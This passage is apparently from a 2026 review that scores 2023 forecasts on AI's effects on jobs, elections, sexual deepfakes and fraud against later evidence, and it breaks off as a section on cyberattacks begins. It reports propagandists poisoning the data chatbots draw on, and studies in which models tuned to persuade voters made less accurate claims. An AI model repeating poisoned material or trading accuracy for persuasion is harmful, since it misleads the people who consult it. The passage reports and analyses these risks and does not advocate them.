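*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is close to the American pattern, although France has stricter employment law. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect in a generally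 weak job market.

American employers attributed about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, roughly 5 percent of all the cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded that year. Unlike payroll data, these counts include a stated reason for the cuts, but employers supply that reason themselves. A company that has hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. The counts also miss jobs that firms never advertise, which is where the payroll evidence shows the effect. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment.

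### Size, timing and who was hit

The record on job losses to mid-2026 fits the predictions of people who expected AI to change more jobs than it removed, including Altman, Montgomery and the ILO's researchers. It does not refute Blumenthal, who was talking about the long term, or Marcus, who tied large losses to AI far more capable than GPT-4. The models of 2026 are much more capable than those the witnesses discussed, but any effect on employment might be delayed. Altman's claim that some jobs would disappear is too weak to be a useful forecast, because almost any new technology eliminates some jobs.

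The 2023 predictions were weakest on timing, and none gave a deadline that has passed. Krishna's falls in 2028 and the World Economic Forum's in 2027. In 2025 Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM's total employment had grown. At that pace IBM would fall far short of 7,800 jobs, though it has more than a year left.

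The forecasters were more accurate about which occupations AI would affect. Rubio expected it to reach educated professions, and Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure was higher in better-paid work and in jobs that involve programming or writing. Three years later, young people's employment had grown in occupations with low exposure scores and shrunk in those with high scores. Among workers over 35, employment growth differed little with exposure. The study had found that occupations requiring more preparation tended to be more exposed, but within those occupations employment fell among the least experienced workers. None of the senators, executives or researchers quoted here had singled out young workers. A legislator who prepared for mass layoffs in 2023 by funding retraining for dismissed workers would have done little for graduates who could not get a first job.

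| Forecaster | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Bank | Size: AI could do a quarter of American work and, as an illustration, replace 7% of jobs | None | Too vague to score |
| Eloundou and colleagues | March 2023 | Laboratory and academics | Who: better-paid jobs, and those with programming and writing, are more exposed | None; a measure of what is possible | Too vague to score; fits the record for young workers |
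| Krishna, IBM | May 2023 | Company executive | Size: AI and automation could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office staff | May 2028 | Not yet due |
| World Economic Forum | May 2023 | International body, from employers' plans | Size: 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created, from all causes | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Blumenthal | May 2023 | Legislator | Size: AI may displace millions of workers | "Long term" | Too vague to score |
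| Altman | May 2023 | Laboratory executive | Size: AI will automate some jobs away and create better ones | None | Too vague to score |
| Montgomery, IBM | May 2023 | Company executive | Who: AI will change every job | None | Too vague to score |
| Marcus | May 2023 | Academic | Timing: very advanced AI will replace a large share of jobs | None; he mentioned 10, 50 and 100 years | Too vague to score |
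| OECD | July 2023 | International body | Size: 27% of jobs are in occupations at high risk of automation | None | Too vague to score |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, ILO | August 2023 | International body | Size: AI will assist far more workers than it replaces | None | Too vague to score; fits the record so far |
| Rubio | September 2023 | Legislator | Size: disruption far beyond that of globalisation and earlier automation | None | Too vague to score |
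| Rubio | September 2023 | Legislator | Who: AI may reach professions that education has protected | None | Too vague to score; fits the record for young workers |

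## Deepfakes and disinformation in elections

Unlike most of the 2023 job forecasts, the warnings about elections had an obvious deadline, the US presidential election of November 2024. Politicians and experts worried that AI would produce far more false political content, that the content would fool people, that it would change who won, and that people would lose trust in elections. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, propagandists can publish many fakes that nobody believes, and voters can lose trust because they keep hearing about fakes they never see.

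### The warnings

In January 2023, Josh Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to change what a group of people think. Goldstein's team expected language models to attract more propagandists by making propaganda cheaper to write, and to allow new tactics such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. They thought this would probably transform influence operations but did not say when.

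At the hearing in May, Hawley described a study in which a language model trained on the media a group of people consumed predicted how the group would answer surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Altman replied that, with an election a year away, the models' ability to persuade people through "interactive disinformation" was one of his greatest concerns. He expected people to adapt, as they had when Photoshop arrived, though he said this would be "like that, but on steroids". Marcus thought chatbots might shift people's politics without anyone intending it. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said that generative AI could shape the outcome of elections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

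Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, was worried about false voting information. She had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in her state, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Altman said OpenAI could detect someone generating such tweets in bulk. It cannot do so when people run models on their own machines.

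In July Russell described a more elaborate threat, in which someone could give a model everything a person had published, ask for a disinformation campaign aimed at that person, and "do that for a million people before lunch". He thought this would have a far greater effect than broadcasting one falsehood to everybody. Amodei said of the misinformation risk that "we're there now", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bengio feared that people would cheaply tune models to act as trolls, and he wanted governments to make social media users prove they were human, ideally in person.

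In September 2023, Warner told LeCun that the two most immediate potential harms of released AI tools were "massive undermining" of trust in elections and in public markets, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee transcript. Eight days later, Klobuchar's committee held a hearing on AI and elections. She and Hawley were among the sponsors of a bill to ban deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates. Some witnesses objected that such rules would also cover legitimate political speech. Congress had not passed the bill by the 2024 election.

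### Where the 90 percent figure came from

The most quoted forecast of the volume of synthetic content was that it would soon make up 90 percent of online content. Nina Schick, who writes about deepfakes, told Yahoo Finance in January 2023 that this might happen by 2025. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published a similar figure for 2026 in a 2022 report, crediting it to "experts" and citing Schick's 2020 book. The book's estimate seems to have come from the head of Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, and to have covered only video.

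If so, Europol's estimate for the whole internet was based on a businessman's guess about his own market, and people who quoted both Europol and Schick were relying on a single source.

The forecast was far too high. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated in October 2025 that AI had written about half of the new English-language articles in a large web archive, and that the share had stopped growing in 2024. The estimate covers only articles, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes. But most of what was online in 2025 dated from before ChatGPT, which is another reason to think the forecast was too high. Graphite also found that few of the AI-written articles appeared in Google's search results.

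### The argument that demand sets the limit

In October 2023, *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that people were worrying about the wrong part of the process. It addressed the common fears about quantity, quality and personalisation one by one.

On quantity, they argue that extra supply matters only if misinformation is scarce or people want more of it than they can find. Neither seems to be true. Misinformation was already free and abundant, and most of it went unnoticed. A small, very active group consumed most of the rest, and sought it out because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. People's attention is also limited, so a million more false posts would mostly compete with existing ones.

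Simon, Altay and Mercier doubted that better fakes would have much effect, because anyone who wanted a convincing fake picture had been able to make one with Photoshop for decades. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see a better fake. AI can also help those outlets. From an earlier estimate of how rare misleading content is, the researchers calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increased that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misleading content.

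A simple example shows where that range comes from. Suppose somebody reads 20 reliable items for every misleading one, and AI doubles the appeal of only the misleading items. The misleading share of this person's reading rises from 1 item in 21 to 2 in 22, or from about 5 percent to 9 percent. Misleading items would have to become twenty times as appealing to make up half of the person's reading. But a propagandist in a close election needs to move only a few voters, which does not require supplying half of what they read.

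They responded to warnings like Russell's by arguing that a tailored message still has to reach people. The sender has to pay for advertising or build an audience, and AI does not make that much cheaper. Studies had also found that targeted political advertising had small effects, partly because people ignore it, and chatbots did not know enough about individual users to tailor messages well.

They thought much the same about the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of a damaging recording of himself in 2017, long before convincing voice clones were widely available. In their view, what matters is whether people already trust the politician.

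They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong news media. They also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them falsehoods. Leaving this out was reasonable in 2023, but much of the newer evidence is about chatbots that converse with people.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, also predicted in 2023 that open models would not cause a wave of misinformation, because distribution was the bottleneck. They tested this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using *WIRED*'s list of AI use in elections around the world.

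In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody had tried to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 deceptions would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to produce with actors, video editors or Photoshop. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it in its collection of falsehoods about the US election. One of those made without AI was a recording of Kamala Harris, slowed down to make her seem to slur her words.

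*WIRED*'s list can include only fakes that somebody noticed and reported, so it would miss skilful fakes that nobody recognised and most AI-written text. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries, so *WIRED* probably missed some. The cost estimates apply to single items. If one fake costs $300 to make by hand, a thousand versions in different languages would cost $300,000, and AI might produce them for very little. The estimates therefore show that the deceptions of 2024 did not need AI, but they do not rule out the mass tailoring that Russell described.

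*What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during the major elections. Clegg was then Meta's president of global affairs, and the company had an interest in a low number. Fact-checkers review only a small part of what people post, and they can't easily tell whether AI wrote a paragraph. Clegg also reported that some influence operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. Meta's figure does not cover X and Telegram, where fake videos that American intelligence agencies linked to Russia appeared.

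Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI misinformation in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European elections they studied, as Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. They found far more in the US campaign, though still a moderate number, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* (2024). An earlier report by the institute, which TechInformed covered, found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. A count of viral cases leaves out private messages and the many small fakes that never spread widely, but it is a good measure of what large numbers of voters saw.

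All three counts were low, and although each misses some cases, they miss different ones. Together they are strong evidence against a flood of deepfakes in 2024, but much weaker evidence about AI-written text. Clegg reported that covert networks got only "incremental" productivity gains from generative AI, so Goldstein and colleagues were right that propagandists would use it, but it had not transformed their work by then.

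Safeguards may be a small part of the reason the counts were low. Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and the sitting president in the month before the vote, and dozens of companies had signed an agreement in February to fight deceptive election content. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone could use an open image model or Photoshop instead. If safeguards had been the main reason, fakes should have been far more common in places without them, and the worldwide lists show no sign of that.

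### Did AI change a result?

The best candidate for a deepfake that changed an election result came shortly before the 2024 election year. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, an audio clip circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Fact-checkers judged it a fake, but it was hard to rebut because Slovak law imposes a media silence before a vote. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five points. The Munich Security Conference considered this perhaps the most concerning case up to September 2024. But Fico's party had led most polls before the clip appeared, and nobody has shown that the clip changed the outcome.

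In January 2024, a robocall with a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that a human impersonator could have recorded the message, and that it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally. Biden won the primary easily. The consultant said he had meant the call as a warning about AI.

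Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner. The allegations centred on networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes. This fits the argument about distribution well, since the alleged manipulation mostly consisted of paying to reach more people.

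Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. His reasons were that there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. Researchers can't rerun an election without the fakes, so a small effect would be almost impossible to detect, though a large one would probably have shown up in the polls.

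The dissenters do not all agree on why the counts were low. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious or promotional, to limit legal and reputational risks. If that is the main reason, the restraint could disappear wherever the law is weak or audiences stop objecting. The low counts would be more likely to last if they were due to limited attention.

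### Trust in elections

Polls allow a rough check on Warner's forecast. After the 2024 election, 88 percent of American voters told the Pew Research Center that officials had run the elections well, up from 59 percent in 2020. The share rose from 21 to 93 percent among Trump's voters and fell from 94 to 84 percent among the Democratic candidate's voters. Americans' trust depended mainly on whether their side had won. AI may have had some small effect, but trust did not collapse as Warner had feared.

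There was some damage on a smaller scale. Stockwell reported that some British voters could not tell whether election material was real. Some people also claimed that a real parliamentary candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. In 2024, researchers interviewed 45 people in Mexico, the United States and Britain for *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*. The participants thought AI mostly made disinformation, an old problem, cheaper to produce, but saw lifelike video and audio as something new.

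In *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer review of the evidence for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. The British candidate's case is a small example, since his accusers had apparently learned to look out for fakes and then mistook something real for one.

### Can a chatbot persuade a voter?

Altman's concern was about conversation, not fake videos, and experiments since 2023 have tested it directly.

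Goldstein and other colleagues first tested written propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), which compared articles from real covert campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same claims. About 24 percent of American participants who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. An old model was nearly as persuasive as the propagandists, which supports the forecast that propaganda would become cheaper but not that it would become more convincing.

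Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested Russell's idea of tailoring in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). GPT-4 wrote political messages, tailoring some to what the researchers knew about each reader. The messages changed people's minds a little, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the best general one.

Conversations with chatbots had larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people discuss an election with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. A chatbot that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.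 In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people to find out what makes AI persuasive. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Personalisation mattered much less. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* concludes that propagandists will present their messages as evidence-heavy policy arguments instead of emotional appeals.

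These results show that Altman was right about what the models can do, but the experiments paid people to take part, so they don't show how many voters a campaign could reach. Suppose a campaign got 2 percent of a state's voters to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot changed the vote of 1 in 25 of them. That would switch 0.08 percent of votes and move the margin by 0.16 points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by about 1.7 points, more than ten times as much. If 20 percent of voters had talked to the same chatbot, it would have nearly closed the gap. The danger therefore depends mostly on how many people talk to the chatbot, as the dissenters' argument implies.

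### Were the dissenters right only about 2024?

When Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote, propagandists had to push their content at people who had not asked for it. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, who ask it questions and often trust the answers. Anyone who controls such a chatbot, or can influence what it says, already has an audience. Marcus's worry about unintended influence fits this situation better than Russell's scenario of a million personal campaigns.

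Propagandists have begun to use data-poisoning attacks, planting false material where chatbots will pick it up and repeat it (Stockwell, 2025, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*). The argument about demand does not fully apply to these attacks, because someone who wants an accurate answer may receive propaganda. Stockwell also found that people had used AI in 2025 to discourage voting and to make falsehoods harder to debunk, and that some political parties were making matters worse. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly, the favourite, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 percent of the vote.

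American parties have also become more open about using deepfakes. That same month, the Republican committee for Senate elections published a video in which an AI version of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer spoke words that the real Schumer had said to Punchbowl News, an online news outlet. The video carried a small label, but Klobuchar had predicted in July 2023 that such a label would not be enough. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, April 2026) reported that most state laws on political deepfakes required only disclosure. In Britain, the Turing Institute has warned about false AI content after terrorist attacks and other crises (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The claim that demand is already satisfied is weakest at such times, because people urgently want news and reliable reports are scarce.

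Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. It is too early to say whether deepfakes or chatbots mattered more this time, since some of the most useful studies of the 2024 election appeared only a year later. The midterms will be a harder test for the dissenters than 2024 was, because there are more deepfakes and the models are far better. Many House races also attract few fact-checkers, which Stockwell thought made small contests more vulnerable.

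The dissenters were right about 2024, and their account of fakes in news feeds will probably remain right, because people's attention will stay limited even if fakes become cheaper to make. Their argument is much less reassuring about chatbots that people choose to consult.

| Speaker | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | January 2023 | Academics and laboratory | Volume: language models will make propaganda cheaper and probably transform influence operations | None | Too vague to score; cheaper, but not transformed by 2024 |
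| Schick | January 2023 | Writer and adviser | Volume: 90% of online content may be synthetic | 2025 | Not borne out |
| Altman | May 2023 | Laboratory executive | Deception: models can persuade people one on one, a significant concern for the election | November 2024 | Partly borne out; the ability was real, but no large-scale use is known |
| Marcus | May 2023 | Academic | Deception: chatbots may shift people's politics without anyone intending it | None | Too vague to score; experiments support the mechanism |
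| Coons | May 2023 | Legislator | Results: AI can shape the outcome of elections | November 2024, from context | Not borne out |
| Klobuchar | May 2023 | Legislator | Volume: chatbots will spread all kinds of false voting information | November 2024 | Partly borne out; chatbots often gave wrong answers, but these did not spread widely |
| Russell | July 2023 | Academic | Deception: disinformation tailored to individuals will work far better than broadcasting | November 2024 | Not borne out |
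| Amodei | July 2023 | Laboratory executive | Deception: the misinformation risk has already arrived | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Warner | September 2023 | Legislator | Trust: AI tools could massively undermine trust in elections | November 2024, from context | Not borne out |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier | October 2023 | Academics | Volume, deception and results: AI will have modest effects at best | None; end of 2024 from context | Borne out |

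## Sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud

The need to reach and persuade many voters held back political deepfakes in 2024, but that limit does little to protect victims of sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud, because the perpetrator needs only one target. Someone can make a fake nude of a classmate from one photograph, or use a short recording to phone a grandmother in her granddaughter's voice. Witnesses and officials reported both harms accurately in 2023, but the two Senate hearings with AI executives spent far more time on elections.

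### What the hearings spent their time on

After playing a clone of his own voice in May, Blumenthal said he had wondered what would have happened if it had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. Fraudsters use the same tool, but his examples were propaganda. He listed both impersonation fraud and the harassment of women among existing harms, and Coons mentioned that AI could impersonate loved ones, but the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript records no senator asking the witnesses about such fraud or harassment. Marcus came closest to a forecast when he said that criminals would "create counterfeit people", a phrase he credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

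Sexual deepfakes came up once in the July hearing, near the end. Blumenthal said a group had adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, specifically to make sexual material without people's consent. He gave this as an example of the risks of open models. In reply, the witnesses discussed biological weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear bombs.

At the same hearing, Klobuchar said small banks had told her they feared scammers would copy a granddaughter's voice and call to ask for money. Amodei answered that scams and misinformation were "two sides of the same coin" and recommended compulsory labels and watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect. Those might help a platform that hosts a video, but they would not help a grandmother who gets such a call, and a criminal can choose a model that adds no watermark. Bengio's suggestion to make penalties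 for counterfeiting people at least as heavy as those for counterfeiting money suited the crime better.

The balance was different on 8 November, when a House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace of South Carolina held a hearing on deepfakes. A simple word count of the three official transcripts shows the difference.

| Hearing | "Election" or "elections" | Words beginning with "porn" | Words beginning with "scam" |
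|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 16 May | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate, 25 July | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| House, 8 November | 4 | 37 | 3 |

The count is crude because it misses Blumenthal's remark about Stable Diffusion, which used other words, and because several of the 37 refer to existing "revenge porn" laws. A hearing on deepfakes was also bound to include more discussion of them. Even so, fraud got little attention at any of the three hearings.

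### Warnings from the House hearing and the agencies

Mace began with a New Jersey high school where boys had circulated AI-made pornographic images of female classmates. Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that 96 percent of deepfake videos were non-consensual pornography. FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation* traces that figure to the Dutch company Sensity, which had counted fewer than 15,000 videos in 2019. The figure is good evidence of what people first used face-swapping for, but it does not show how many victims there were by 2023.

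Sam Gregory, head of the human rights organisation WITNESS, made the most specific predictions, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). He expected the tools to become easier to tailor and to instruct in plain language, and their output to become more realistic. He also expected video to improve eventually, as images and audio had. One minute of recorded speech was already enough to fake a voice. He pointed out that detecting fakes does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image.

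David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who had run a detection programme for the Pentagon's research agency, thought that finding and removing fakes was no longer a solution. He said current detectors were perhaps 85 percent accurate, and that even 99.9 percent accuracy would produce too many false alarms. On a service with 100 million uploads a day, an error rate of one in a thousand could mean 100,000 wrongly flagged files daily.

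The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, had begun recording AI-made examples in May. After a five-week study, its chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, said in *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI* that there was still a chance to get ahead of the technology. By 25 October the charity was warning in *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) that AI-made abuse images threatened to "overwhelm" the internet.

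The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told consumers in March 2023 that a scammer needed only a short clip of a relative's voice to clone it. Its chair, Lina Khan, wrote in the *New York Times* in May that AI risked "turbocharging" fraud. Europol said in March that "dark" language models, built to produce harmful output, might become an important criminal business. None of these warnings included a date or an estimate of scale.

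### Counting child abuse images

The IWF based its October warning on a month's study of one dark web forum. Its analysts examined 11,108 AI images and judged that 2,978 showed child sexual abuse and broke British law, according to *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023). Of those, 2,562 (86 percent) were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real photographs. The warning was therefore already accurate about what the technology could do.

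The charity's annual figures are harder to compare, because it sometimes counts web pages and sometimes images. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports 51 web addresses with illegal AI images for 2023. The charity confirmed 245 reports in 2024, nearly five times as many. That October, the IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* (2024) announced a 6 percent rise, but it compared 74 reports in six months with 70 in the previous twelve, so the monthly rate had roughly doubled.

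One web page may hold a single picture or thousands. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic abuse in 2025. That is less than three times the number they found on one forum in one month of 2023. The number of AI-made videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, as Gregory had expected.

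The IWF confirmed about 291,000 web pages of child abuse material in 2024, and fewer than one in a thousand contained AI images. By this measure, AI images have not overwhelmed the internet. The figures leave out images that nobody has found, however, including those that offenders make and keep on their own computers.

American figures look far more alarming, but the 2025 total is a very poor measure of how many images people made with AI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it had gathered, but not yet used, to train AI.

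### Pupils and Grok

Surveys of young people come closer to measuring the harm Mace described. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, reported that 15 percent of high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. One widely known image could lead hundreds of students at a school to answer yes, so this figure doesn't show how many were victims. The child-protection group Thorn asked young people about their own experience, and about one in seventeen said someone had made such an image of them. If that is even roughly right, millions of people have been affected, far more than any count of reports suggests.

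The largest known episode involved a closed model. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of invented people, so it is not a count of victims. It also cannot be added to the IWF's figures, because IWF analysts judge each image individually against British law.

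In 2023, Blumenthal and several House witnesses linked sexual deepfakes mainly to open models. xAI could control how people used Grok, but people had already made sexual deepfakes with it by the time xAI restricted the feature in January, after regulators in several countries intervened. Keeping a model closed protects people from this abuse only if its owner uses that control.

Witnesses at the House hearing had complained that most laws on intimate images did not clearly cover synthetic ones. Congress closed much of that gap in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them on request. The removal rule took effect in May 2026, too late to help Grok's victims or to have affected whether any forecast about 2024 or 2025 came true.

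### How much fraud involves AI?

The most expensive known case involved Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024, within nine months of Marcus's testimony about counterfeit people, an employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the finance chief, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious until several familiar colleagues appeared on a video call. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee sent about $25 million in fifteen transfers.

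Cloned-voice calls are harder to confirm. Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had heard her daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded a ransom, but her daughter was safe. DeStefano was sure the voice was a clone, but nobody could prove it, and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's crying for her child's. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using short cloned clips to pose as relatives in trouble, though it did not say how many cases there had been. Klobuchar's bankers had therefore been right about the method.

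Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and about $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. For 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints connected with AI, with losses of about $890 million, or 4 percent of the total. Those AI figures depend on what victims noticed, so they leave out people who never realised that a voice or message was synthetic and may include people who blamed AI for an ordinary scam.

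The FTC's figures for impostor scams, the category that voice cloning should affect most, rose much more slowly. Reported losses were $2.6 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. Many victims never report a fraud, but unless reporting became much rarer, losses grew too slowly in those two years to fit Khan's word "turbocharging". Even with a convincing voice, a scammer still has to find a suitable victim and move the money before a bank stops it.

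| Unit | Who counted | Figures | How the count identifies AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with child abuse images made by AI | IWF | 51 in 2023; 245 in 2024 | Analysts' judgement |
| Realistic AI images and videos of child abuse | IWF | 8,029 in 2025 | Analysts' judgement |
| Students who know of a sexual deepfake at school | Center for Democracy and Technology | 15% in 2023–24 | Students' answers |
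| Losses to all internet crime | FBI | $12.5 billion in 2023; $20.9 billion in 2025 | It does not; a separate count covers complaints connected with AI |
| Losses to impostor scams | FTC | $2.7 billion in 2023; $2.95 billion in 2024 | It does not |

### A consultancy's $40 billion

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, a growth rate of 32 percent a year. News reports and fraud-detection companies have repeated the figure since.

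Deloitte's arithmetic is slightly off, since four years of growth at 32 percent would give about $37 billion. The bigger problem is the starting point, which is close to the FBI's total losses for all internet crime in 2023, most of which had nothing to do with generative AI. That total had already grown from $3.5 billion in 2019, or about 37 percent a year, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Extending that trend would have given about $45 billion for 2027, more than Deloitte predicted with the effect of AI included.

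Losses could therefore reach $40 billion without AI having caused the increase, or fall short even if AI-assisted fraud grew quickly. To reach $40 billion, they would have to rise by about 38 percent a year from the 2025 total. Estimating AI's effect would require an estimate of losses without AI, which Deloitte's headline figure does not provide.

### Why these harms came early

Sexual deepfakes were common before 2023 because they were easy to make and could humiliate the victim without fooling anyone or reaching an audience larger than one school class. Doermann told the House that anyone could download the software and run it on an ordinary laptop, and Gregory said that consumer apps could already remove the clothes from a picture of a woman.

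Fraud does require deception, but it can be profitable even if almost everybody sees through it. If a cloned-voice call costs $1 and one in a thousand succeeds, with an average loss of $5,000, the scammer earns $5 for every dollar spent. A political campaign with the same success rate would change one voter's mind in a thousand, which would rarely decide an election. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about limited attention therefore applies much more to propaganda than to either of these crimes.

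The harms were easy to foresee but hard to measure. Blumenthal, Mace and the IWF were largely describing cases that had already occurred, so they only had to assume that cheap tools would improve and that people would keep misusing them. But the cases are scattered among private victims, many of whom feel ashamed or do not know that AI was involved. Most of the warnings pointed in the right direction, but few can be judged conclusively.

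| Speaker | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | March 2023 | Government analysts | "Dark" language models may become an important criminal business | None | Too vague to score |
| Khan, FTC | May 2023 | Government official | AI risks turbocharging fraud | None | Too vague to score; impostor losses rose slowly to 2024 |
| Marcus | May 2023 | Academic | Criminals will create counterfeit people | None | Too vague to score; the Arup case fits |
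| Blumenthal | July 2023 | Legislator | People have adapted an open image model to make non-consensual sexual material | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Klobuchar, relaying small banks | July 2023 | Legislator | Scammers will imitate relatives' voices to get money | None stated; end of 2024 from context | Borne out; the number of cases is unknown |
| IWF | October 2023 | Charity | AI child abuse images threaten to overwhelm the internet | None | Too vague to score; numbers rose, but remained a small share of reports in 2024 |
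| Gregory | November 2023 | Human rights organisation | Deepfake video will eventually improve as images and audio have | None | Too vague to score; fits the record |

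## AI-assisted cyberattacks

Hackers, like phone scammers, can profit even if most of their attempts fail. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, pointed out that an attacker loses little when a model writes faulty malware, whereas a similar mistake by a defender could lead to a serious breach. Despite this tolerance for error, AI seems to have changed hacking later than it changed fraud. The companies and agencies that watch for such attacks reported only modest effects in 2024, and a sharp rise came only in the autumn of 2026. Hardly any of the 2023 forecasts about hacking gave a date, so how accurate they seem depends on when one checks them.

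### What people expected in 2023

The forecasts covered phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files), malicious software, the discovery of flaws in other people's software, and attacks that run with little human help.
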